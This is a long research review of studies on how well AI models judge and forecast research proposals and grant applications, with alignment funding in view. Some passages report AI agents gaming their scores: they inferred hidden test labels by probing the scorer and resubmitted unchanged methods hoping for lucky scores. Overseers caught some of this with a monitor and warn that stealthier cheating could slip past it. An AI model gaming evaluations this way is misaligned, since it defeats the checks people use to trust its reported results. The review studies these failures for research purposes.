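Some AI judges are also poor at ranking. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists with recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-written hypotheses about their own research problems. The 6,749 who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings. None of the three AI judges' scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The judges gave most hypotheses scores a little above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made only a small difference.

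Bao and colleagues also paired up hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. A judge that could search the literature picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher 55% of the time for probability of being true, 43% for novelty and 41% for feasibility. The last two figures are below 50% partly because the judge often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score. These judges were 2025 models and scored each hypothesis separately, so a newer model that compared the two directly might do better.

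### A preference for AI-written proposals

Funders increasingly receive proposals from both people and AI, so a judge biased toward one kind of author can distort the results. In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared human and AI plans for the same ideas. For each of eight projects, a researcher and three AI assistants each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers gave the human and AI plans the same average score, about 3.5 out of 5.

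Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also gave the human plans about 3.5, but gave the AI plans more than 4.4. With a gap that large, a typical AI plan would outscore roughly nine in ten human plans. The gap was widest for clarity and resource planning, and narrower for choice of methods. Neither judge favoured models from its own company, since both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest scores. The study covers only eight projects, and the human reviewers were among its authors, but both AI judges preferred the AI plans in all eight.

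AI judges may prefer AI's ideas as well as its writing. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed the research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. They gave models the earlier work that each question built on and asked for five new questions. In 50 cases, two experts judged whether GPT-5.5's best question or the real one was less obvious. One expert preferred the real question 78% of the time, and the other 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52%.

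The AI judges' figures probably exaggerate their preference for GPT-5.5's questions, because the best of five was compared with a single real question. A judge that scored at random, without ties, would rate the best of the five higher 83% of the time. The experts' preference for the real questions is harder to dismiss. They described many of GPT-5.5's questions as narrow and too close to the earlier papers.

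A better rubric might help. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro specifically whether each question stayed too close to one source, it rated the models' questions as narrower than the real ones.

Experts do not always prefer human ideas. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. The human writers had only ten days, and estimated that their ideas were about average by their own standards. The real questions in the 2026 study came from papers that were among the most cited in their fields, so GPT-5.5 was compared with much stronger human work.

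A model wrote all the proposals in TASTE, so a preference for AI writing can't explain the low scores there. That preference would matter more in a real funding round, where a careful human proposal could lose to a better-presented AI one.

### Training a judge on past decisions

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, can teach a judge the standards of a field. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 4,479 management pitches labelled with the tier of the journal that published them. The models correctly identified the tier of new pitches 55–59% of the time, compared with 31.1% for models without fine-tuning. In the seven other fields they tried, the best fine-tuned model's accuracy ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Fine-tuning one of the models cost about $10 per field.

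The trained models also did better than 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who individually were right 36% of the time. The editors' majority vote was right 42% of the time on the 89 pitches where the vote had a clear winner. But the models were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the editors judged pitches that left out the methods and results they normally rely on. The comparison shows that a trained model can predict where an article was published, but not that it can judge how good the article's idea is.

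Most of the improvement came from learning where the journals set their standards. When GPT-4.1 compared two pitches, training raised its accuracy only from 76% to 84%. The models may also have learned which topics and phrases each tier of journal tends to publish. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches to short statements, one small model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while that of the larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55% to 49%. The larger model seems to have relied less on exact wording.

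Standards also change over time. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 47% on recent articles, compared with 58% for the same model trained on newer decisions. It predicted the top tier about 50% too often, because journals have become more selective.

Trained models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Across the eight fields, they were right about 95% of the time on the 10% of pitches where they were most confident. GPT-5.5 without this training was badly overconfident. A funder could use a well-calibrated judge for the clear cases and have people decide the rest. However, the judge's confidence would be about what past decision-makers would have done, including their mistakes.

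Extra reasoning did not help in these tests. Across all eight fields, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with a high level of reasoning and 32.3% without it. A model trained to reason before answering scored 40%, lower than one trained to give the label directly. Extra reasoning did help Fable 5 judge alignment proposals, perhaps because journal tiers depend more on a field's habits than on what a reader can infer from the pitch.

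Expert ratings can also be used to train AI judges. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on ratings from the scientists in their study, and it then picked the hypothesis the scientists preferred in 62–69% of pairs in biology and 62–67% in social science. They compare this with 61% agreement between human reviewers, but that figure comes from reviews of conference submissions, so it does not show that the model matched people at judging hypotheses. The scientists also rated hypotheses similar to their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, so a judge trained on their ratings may learn to favour familiar ideas.

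### Where AI judges did as well as people

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report that an AI judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. Their system looks for plausible research directions that existing researchers are unlikely to think of. An automated pipeline ran small experiments on the system's ideas and on ideas from other sources, then wrote reports. To check whether GPT-5.5 could judge these reports, they asked 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare one pair each, with five people per pair.

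GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. If the experts were equally accurate, each would have been right about 70% of the time, so even a perfect judge would have agreed with them only about 70% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's rate. But the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 54% to 80%, so its lead over the experts could be due to chance. It also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. Random guessing would match at least eight about one time in eighteen.

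The judges in this test could read about results, which a proposal would not have. Two of the paper's authors co-founded a company that develops research-discovery tools. A larger test might confirm the result, but Si and colleagues warn that an AI judge can be more consistent than people and still rely on superficial features that happen to correlate with high scores.

The evidence from King and Worthington is stronger, but it concerns reviews of finished papers. Their AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts, whose reviews the papers' authors had mostly rated highly. The AI reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8, had the complete manuscript, including figures and tables, and could find errors by checking one part against another.

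Other comparisons of AI and human reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at BMJ Open, a medical journal, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria.

### Which results apply to alignment research

The table compares four tests in which untrained AI judges had to choose between two options, so that guessing would score about 50%.

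| Test | Material | Differences in quality | Source of the right answers | AI judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Untested proposals | Top and bottom quarters | Average of a few reviews | 43–53% |
| Chen and colleagues | Untested proposals | Strong and weak AI systems | Individual experts | 60–73% |
| Artiles and colleagues | Reports on small experiments | Not fixed in advance | Individual experts | 68% |
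| Gong and colleagues | Pitches from published articles | Different journal tiers | Journals' decisions | 74–79% |

Scores tend to be higher when the work is finished and when the right answers come from a more reliable source. A journal's decision combines the views of several reviewers and an editor, who have all seen the results. The proposals in the 2024 study had only two or three reviews each, so some of them ended up in the wrong quarter by chance, which lowered the scores of both people and AI. The AI judges in that study were also much weaker models, so it is hard to say how much each factor matters.

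Alignment proposals are most like the untested proposals in the first two rows, because they have no results to read and the experts who judge them often disagree. Even the second row may be too optimistic for a funder's final choices, which are usually between proposals of similar quality. Chen and colleagues also built their test around papers that propose new methods, leaving out papers on benchmarks or evaluations, which are a large part of alignment research. TASTE's best score of 60% is about what one would expect from these results.

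Findings about how well AI judges assess soundness should carry over to alignment better than findings about how well they assess importance. Similar principles determine whether an experiment can test its hypothesis in alignment and in the rest of machine learning, so the excessive leniency that Ho and colleagues found is likely to appear in alignment too. Judging importance depends more on what a particular field values, which the models in the social sciences learned through fine-tuning.

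Alignment research has much less data for that kind of training. Gong and colleagues used at least 2,094 examples for each field, while AISI's Alignment Project had just over 800 applications. Its assessors also considered the strength of each team, so a judge trained on their decisions might learn to recognise experienced applicants instead of good ideas. To avoid this, funders could pool their past applications and have experts relabel them without seeing who wrote them. They would have to repeat this as the field changed.

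## Whether AI judges can predict which ideas will work

An AI judge that matches expert opinion perfectly will also repeat the experts' mistakes, so some studies test judges against experimental results instead. Most of these studies test judges on machine-learning methods, which are easy to compare by their scores on standard tests called benchmarks.

### Learning from past results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test from published papers. Each item contains a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. The judge predicts which method did better on more of the benchmarks.

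Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract methods and results from conference papers and to describe each method without saying how well it performed. For older methods, the model used the original paper, because authors often describe competing methods briefly or unfavourably. The researchers only paired methods that the same paper had compared, since results from different papers may reflect different settings. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. This left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, which students checked against the papers. Every test pair included at least one method published after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

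The system first uses an agent to search for earlier papers on similar methods or their components, summarise them and discard the irrelevant ones. The agent only has access to papers from before June 2024, so it can't look up the answer. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the 6,000 pairs, then reads the goal, the two methods and the summaries, and predicts the winner. An answer counts as correct only if the system picks the right method in both presentation orders.

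This system was right on 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51% even with the retrieved papers, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But under the both-orders rule, a judge that guesses scores 50% only if it always gives the same verdict in both orders. If it guesses separately for each order, it scores 25%, so GPT-4.1 may have had some skill even without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned system certainly had some, because neither kind of guessing could produce 77% on so many pairs.

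The system did not depend on any single shortcut that Wen and colleagues tested, though it leaned slightly towards complex and specialised methods. One possible shortcut was to pick whichever method looked newer, since authors usually report that their new method beats older ones. But the system was about as accurate when the older method had won. Wen and colleagues also had a model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the system scored 81% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it pointed to the wrong one.

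For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each pair and about nine minutes spent on each judgement. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49%), and the system was right on 29 (64%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, gave 27 correct (60%). If the system and the majority vote were equally skilled and their errors independent, a gap of seven pairs or more would still occur about one time in seven. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% if all five had guessed at random, so the experts had little shared opinion for a vote to reveal.

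The last test used 35 unpublished ideas for new ways to prompt language models. AI had written half of them and researchers the other half, and other researchers had since carried them out. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the baseline it was meant to beat. After they removed ties, 33 pairs remained, and the system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

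Pairing new ideas with baselines also makes this result hard to interpret. If 64% of the new ideas had failed to beat their baselines, a judge that rejected every new idea would have scored just as well. A funder has to choose between new ideas, which is a different task from predicting whether one idea will beat an existing method.

### Smaller models and unfamiliar fields

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a much smaller model can learn this task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards in natural language processing, each comparing two methods on one benchmark. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on most of these pairs and kept 869 for testing. The table shows how often each model was right whichever method came first.

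| Test pairs | Qwen3-8B before training | Best trained version | GPT-5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language leaderboards | 25% | 77% | 61% |
| Leaderboards in other fields | 13% | 49% | 46% |
| Pairs from Wen and colleagues | 20% | 67% | Not tested |

The 77% probably overstates how well the model would forecast new research. The training and test methods came from the same leaderboards and similar years, so the model could have learned what tended to work on those benchmarks at the time. On recent results in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, no model scored above 50%, which is what consistent guessing would score. This test was also harder because some of its pairs compared methods with nearly identical results.

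The third test is more encouraging. The small model scored 67%, well above guessing, on pairs that came from several areas of AI and shared no ideas with its training data. So some of what it learned carried over to another collection of AI methods, though it did not match the system trained on pairs of that kind.

Mule and colleagues also trained versions that write out their reasoning before they answer. These scored 69–73% on the language leaderboards, but some of the explanations were poor. One version stopped writing out its reasoning partway through training, and when the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another version's explanations often cited one idea being more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A funder who overrules a judge because its explanation is weak could therefore be rejecting a correct forecast. A persuasive explanation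 doesn't guarantee that the forecast is correct, either.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

The unpublished prompting ideas came from a larger experiment that compared reviewers' scores for ideas before and after researchers carried them out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from their 2024 study, in which reviewers had rated AI ideas above human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. New reviewers then scored the projects from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written the idea.

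| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. The human ideas ended up scoring slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' did.

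Many of the original reviewers had scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One AI idea for making a model more empathetic worked little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Six of the AI ideas originally included human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

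The scores before and after the work were barely related. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 among AI ideas, so the ideas that most excited reviewers beforehand tended, if anything, to score lower afterward. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, these figures are very imprecise. Noise in the reviews also weakens the correlations. If these reviewers were about as reliable as those at the Research Council of Norway, the correlation would be only about 0.5 even if each idea's true quality stayed the same.

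The experiment gives a reason not to train an AI judge on proposal ratings alone, though it does not show that judging proposals is useless. A judge trained that way could learn to reward the qualities that made the AI ideas look better than they were. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past projects instead. Their study covered only prompting methods, and only six of the 43 projects were about safety.

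### Using citations as the result

Carrying out ideas takes too long to produce as many training examples as citations do. Tong and colleagues trained a judge on citations, and it also became better at predicting other signs of approval. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 89% at picking which of two conference submissions had received better review scores, and from 78% to 86% at picking which of two papers had attracted more attention online. Training still helped when both papers had links to the same academic or covered closely matched topics, so the judge was not just recognising famous authors or fashionable subjects.

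But the judge reads the abstracts of finished papers, which usually include the results. It also learns to reason about popularity. In one example, it correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would get more citations than one on generating training data, partly on the grounds that methods for generating data change quickly. This reasoning is sensible for predicting citations but provides little evidence about whether either method works.

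*TastyBench* removed the results from papers before asking models to judge them. It ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. A model reduced each abstract to its core idea, and judges then compared the ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when told to choose the project that would gather citations fastest. Longer descriptions of the methods did not help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the full introductions and methods, which often discuss results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking.

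Missing results are only one possible reason these models did so much worse than the judge trained by Tong and colleagues. The *TastyBench* papers were all on similar topics and each had at least 20 citations, so they were harder to tell apart. *TastyBench* also had no human comparison, so nobody knows how well experts would have done.

Citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a piece of work. Methods that are easy to adopt tend to get more of them, and citations may also reflect the authors' reputation or access to computing power. Failed projects often go unpublished, so a judge trained on citations has few examples to learn from of ideas that did not work. Citations are an especially poor guide to safety. Every paper in the *TastyBench* ranking proposed a way to make models better at tasks such as maths and coding, so a judge could rank them perfectly without being able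 to identify research that makes AI safer.

### Running the experiments instead

Forecasts are most valuable when experiments are expensive. Suppose that a fifth of ideas work and a team can test one idea from each pair. If it picks at random, one test in five will succeed. If a judge picks the better idea with probability a whenever only one of the two works, the success rate is

p² + 2p(1 − p)a,

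where p is the share of ideas that work. With p = 0.2 and a = 0.77, the success rate is 29%, so the team needs about 3.5 tests for each success instead of five. If a test takes 103 hours of a researcher's time, the judge saves about 155 hours per success. If a test takes half an hour on one chip, it saves 45 minutes, and the team might as well test both ideas.

Anthropic has built agents for problems where tests are this cheap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues gave them the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. This resembles the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered":

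(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so if experts had selected the directions beforehand, they could have ruled out some of the best work.

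Having an AI select ideas beforehand did not work well either. In early trials, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before the agents ran any experiments, and the agents made much less progress than when they started with only a vague direction. Too many of the ideas were variations on the same approach, and many that sounded principled did not work. Agents with a vague direction could change course after an early failure.

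The best methods did not always work on new data or a different model. The researchers tried two of them on new data, and one worked for both maths and coding while the other worked only for maths. One of the top methods gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. They also worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

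### From one problem to ten

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed had about half an hour to train a small model on one chip. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

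(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They combined the three to five benchmarks for each problem with a geometric mean, which favors methods that improve all of them. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other gives a score of 40%, and making no progress on one of them gives zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

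The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, and most appeared in longer simulated conversations. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

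The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed ideas. The comparison was unequal because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts. The result is stronger evidence for the value of running many experiments than for the agents having better taste.

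A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

The two projects reached different conclusions about diversity. In the weak-to-strong project, agents given different starting directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training (training a model on its own outputs). Wen and colleagues therefore ask whether automated research needs taste at all, or only enough variety.

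The agents in the later project also converged on similar methods. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Results were no better on problems where the agents explored more widely. Performance was also similar between 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

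One possible explanation is that the later agents began by surveying previous research on well-studied problems. If they found a good approach there, converging on it would do little harm. Variety may matter more on a new problem, where nobody knows which approach is good. The weak-to-strong comparison used only one team of nine agents per condition, so the advantage of diversity there could also be partly luck.

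Making experiments easier to run will not remove the need for judgement. Chen and colleagues expect some future failures to appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each test slow. They recommend training forecasters, like the one built from conference papers, to decide which experiments to run first. Someone still has to choose the problem and the benchmark, which is much harder when nobody knows how to measure success.

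### Whether judgement carries over to questions without a score

Training on measurable results would be much more useful for alignment if it also improved judgement where nobody can measure the result. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call the most difficult cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear standard for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Their examples include deciding what an experiment implies about a future system and whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

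Optimists expect that training on an ever wider range of measurable tasks will produce general skills. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an example of this view. Models already write well, although no formula defines good writing. But people can usually recognise good writing, so they can train a model on their reactions. If people can't reliably recognise a good alignment argument, success at writing is weak evidence that the same approach will work there.

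Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests. It might then also be good at designing experiments to reveal whether another model is honest, because both tasks depend on understanding how models behave. But if the existing tests do not really measure honesty, the model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments, and checking its predictions would not reveal the problem.

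The evidence from the forecasting studies is mixed. The small model trained by Mule and colleagues did well on a separately built collection of AI methods, but showed no clear skill on leaderboards outside language processing. Both tests had measurable answers, and generalizing to questions without any score is harder.

Some parts of research judgement may carry over better than others. A judge trained on past results could plausibly help with disagreements about facts, which Baig and colleagues found were the most common kind among safety researchers. But it would have no special authority on disagreements about priorities, which were almost as common.

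Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could test this directly. Researchers would train copies of a model on different measurable tasks. One copy could learn from benchmark results, another from citations and a third from expert preferences. The researchers would then test the copies on research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. Each copy would see what was known when a real project began and choose between possible next steps, and the researchers would compare its choices with what the field later discovered. Using an older model would give them more discoveries to test it on.

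The experiment would need a control, because training can make a judge more consistent without improving its judgement of research ideas. One copy of the judge could train for just as long on comparisons unrelated to research. If the copy trained on benchmark results chose better than this control, some of the judgement it learned from those results would have carried over.

An easier first step would be to run the same copies on TASTE. Because its proposals have no measurable results, this would show only whether the model had moved closer to the researchers' opinions. TASTE also has only 92 pairs, so training would have to raise a model's score by about 15 percentage points for the improvement to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

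Completed projects provide a better but imperfect standard. Because somebody managed to solve these problems, they are probably easier to check than those that remain open. Success on them would show that an AI judge's judgement can carry over to questions that nobody could answer at the time. Applying that result to questions that stay unanswered would still require extrapolation.

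## What innovation contests and grant sifting show

Predicting which research idea will work is hard even for a trained judge. A funder with 800 applications may only need to know which ones its reviewers can safely leave unread, which is easier. Companies that run innovation contests have faced this problem for years, because they receive thousands of short ideas, most of them weak. Research funders increasingly face it too. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships and by 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT came out.

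### Rejecting weak ideas in innovation contests

Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?*, studied 21 contests that the company Hyve ran for large firms such as Lufthansa and Volkswagen. The contests collected 4,191 ideas for products, services and business models from 1,467 people. Experts, usually from the client firm, rated every idea and shortlisted 12 to 30 per contest, and a jury chose the winners from the shortlist. Bell and colleagues counted an idea as good if it was shortlisted. Roughly a tenth of the ideas were.

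Their AI was far simpler than a language model. It was a statistical formula that could use up to 14 measures of an idea's wording and its author's contacts on the platform. They fitted it on 20 contests, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every contest had served as the test. The fitting method discards measures that add little, and only one measure survived in all 21 rounds. Bell and colleagues call it word atypicality:

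1 − (words the idea shares with the other ideas / all the different words in the idea and the others).

An idea scores low if it uses many of the same words as other entries in the contest. Short entries with odd words tend to score higher than long, detailed ones.

Given one shortlisted idea and one rejected idea, the formula would rank the shortlisted one higher about 73% of the time. That was too weak to replace the experts in choosing the best ideas, but the formula worked well as a filter. It could remove 44% of all ideas while losing 14% of the good ones. Hyve's director had said clients would accept losing 15% of the good ideas to remove a quarter of the total, or 30% to remove half. Bell and colleagues picked the cut-off where the formula beat this standard by the most, so it might do slightly worse in a new contest.

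The same formula can be a good filter and a poor selector because most ideas are bad. Suppose experts would shortlist 10 ideas out of 100. Rejecting 44 with the formula loses one or two of those ten, so about 97% of the rejections are correct, compared with 90% if the 44 were rejected at random. If the client instead shortlisted the formula's top ten, only about three of them would be on the experts' list.

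Bell and colleagues also describe a two-step version that removed 21% of ideas without losing any winners. This result is weaker than it looks because ten of the contests had only 12 winners between them, and removing 21% of ideas at random would keep all 12 about one time in seventeen. The researchers tried 3,283 combinations of measures and cut-offs for the first step alone, so some of them could have kept every winner by luck.

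Another contest, from a consumer goods company, provides better evidence. The company's own experts shortlisted 54 of 2,947 ideas and funded five. Hyve's experts then judged all the ideas without knowing the result and rejected 62% of them, including four of the five that the company had funded. A formula using only word atypicality could reject the same share and keep all five. Random rejection at that rate would keep all five less than 1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to Hyve's experts, because the company had asked them for any ideas they considered good, and it rests on only five winners. The formula also did less well on the full shortlist, rejecting 24% of the shortlisted ideas when it rejected 61% of all ideas.

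Managers separately rated some of the ideas. Word atypicality had a correlation of −0.31 with their ratings of how well an idea was communicated and −0.19 with their ratings of its sales potential. No measure of wording or contacts had a correlation with innovativeness stronger than 0.12 in either direction. The filter therefore seems to work mostly by removing badly explained ideas. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the experts, too, may have favoured eloquent descriptions. If so, the experts share the formula's bias, and the test cannot detect it. Nobody developed the rejected ideas, so their market value is unknown.

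A filter like this would probably be much less effective today. Counting words was almost as accurate as the filter, and Bell and colleagues warn that contestants could beat a word count by padding their entries. A language model can now turn a one-line idea into a long, complete and on-topic entry, so length is weak evidence of how much thought the author gave it.

Language models can judge ideas on more than their vocabulary. *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems* (Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model and a crowd of ordinary people with expert juries on 104 ideas from Climate CoLab, an online platform for climate change proposals. The model and the crowd both showed some ability to evaluate the ideas. The crowd did worse in contests that required specialised knowledge, but the model did not. This is mildly encouraging for alignment research,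 which is also specialised, though 104 ideas are too few to rule out a moderate drop in the model's performance.

### What AI advice does to human screeners

Most funders that use AI for sifting say that people remain in charge. How much this protects applicants depends on whether people overrule the AI when it is wrong.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) worked with MIT Solve to test how AI help affects screening decisions in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. They had 228 screeners decide whether 48 submissions to a health challenge should go forward. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation and its reasons. Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission than those who worked alone.

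On objective criteria, which screeners can check against the submission, they followed the AI about equally often with and without reasons. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement and give screeners less to check the reasons against, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons.

Many of the extra rejections may have been right, since AI help brought evaluations closer to those of experts. But a screener who agrees with the AI because its reasons sound convincing adds little protection against the AI's mistakes.

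MIT Solve has since found that its AI tool's reasons are less reliable than its decisions. In its first year of use, the tool estimated each submission's probability of passing and sorted it into "pass", "fail" or "to review". Staff audited 80 of the submissions it had passed or failed and agreed with 70 of the decisions. But in 53% of the cases where staff and the tool both failed a submission, staff thought at least one of the tool's reasons was wrong. Most of these errors concerned how well the idea fitted the challenge or how it used technology. Staff considered 63% of the tool's longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

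A tool that is usually right, but for partly wrong reasons, is hard to supervise. Screeners may overrule a correct verdict after checking its reasons carefully, or trust those reasons and misunderstand what is wrong with the idea. Funders could reduce the tool's influence by asking screeners to record their own verdict before they see its explanation.

The direction of the disagreements is more reassuring. In eight of the ten, the tool passed a submission that people would have failed, which only adds some reading time at the next stage. In the other two, it failed a submission that people had passed. After a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one of these. The other was a real mistake, although reviewers thought the submission would not have become a semi-finalist.

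MIT Solve does not report how many of the 80 decisions were rejections, so the single wrongful rejection does not establish a low error rate. If half were rejections, the error rate among them was 2.5%, and with only 40 cases the true rate could be as high as 13%.

MIT Solve is considering stricter cut-offs. Human reviewers rejected between 59% and 73% of the "to review" submissions, depending on the category. Only 3% of all "to review" submissions became semi-finalists, and less than 1% became finalists or winners. Failing the whole group automatically would save a lot of work, but it would have eliminated the semi-finalists that MIT Solve found only because staff read these submissions.

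### How well AI scores research grants

Grant applications resemble alignment proposals more than contest entries do, because researchers write them and other researchers judge them. The largest test is *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, in which Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) used 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored each application ten times with slightly different prompts, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. If we treat the reviewers' averages as correct, the model would pick the better of two applications 57% to 61% of the time.

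Noise in the reviewers' scores lowers that correlation. Two reviewers of the same application had a correlation of only 0.24 with each other, and each application usually had between two and six reviews. To estimate how well someone tracks the view that a very large group of reviewers would reach, one can divide their correlation with a single reviewer by the square root of the correlation between reviewers:

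correlation with the large group = correlation with one reviewer / √(correlation between reviewers).

The model's correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, which gives about 0.38. The corresponding figure for a human reviewer is 0.24 / √0.24, or about 0.49. By this measure, the model was roughly three quarters as good as one reviewer, so the suggestion that it could replace one of several reviewers is fairly plausible.

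The model did worse at matching the scores of the panels that met after the reviews. Its scores had a correlation of 0.17 with the panel members' average and 0.14 with a single member's score, compared with 0.38 between two members. Part of the gap arises because panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which would make them agree more. They also scored only the applications that had survived the first stage, and removing the weakest applications lowers any judge's correlation. But a funder that wanted AI to make the final choice would also have only strong applications left.

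These figures may understate what AI can do. Much stronger models exist, but UKRI kept the applications in a closed computing environment, so the test used only models small enough to run there. The models also received only two sections of each application and no information about the team or the budget. But two models trained to reason before answering did worse than Gemma, so a more sophisticated model is not necessarily a better judge.

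Older applications gave similar results. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Thelwall et al., 2026) tested models on applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The average correlation with expert scores was 0.22. Gemma had the highest, 0.33, when it read only titles and summaries. That is about half the correlation between reviewers, and it fell to 0.24 when Gemma read the full texts. With 142 applications, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test short summaries before paying for a model to read everything.

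### What a weak judge is worth

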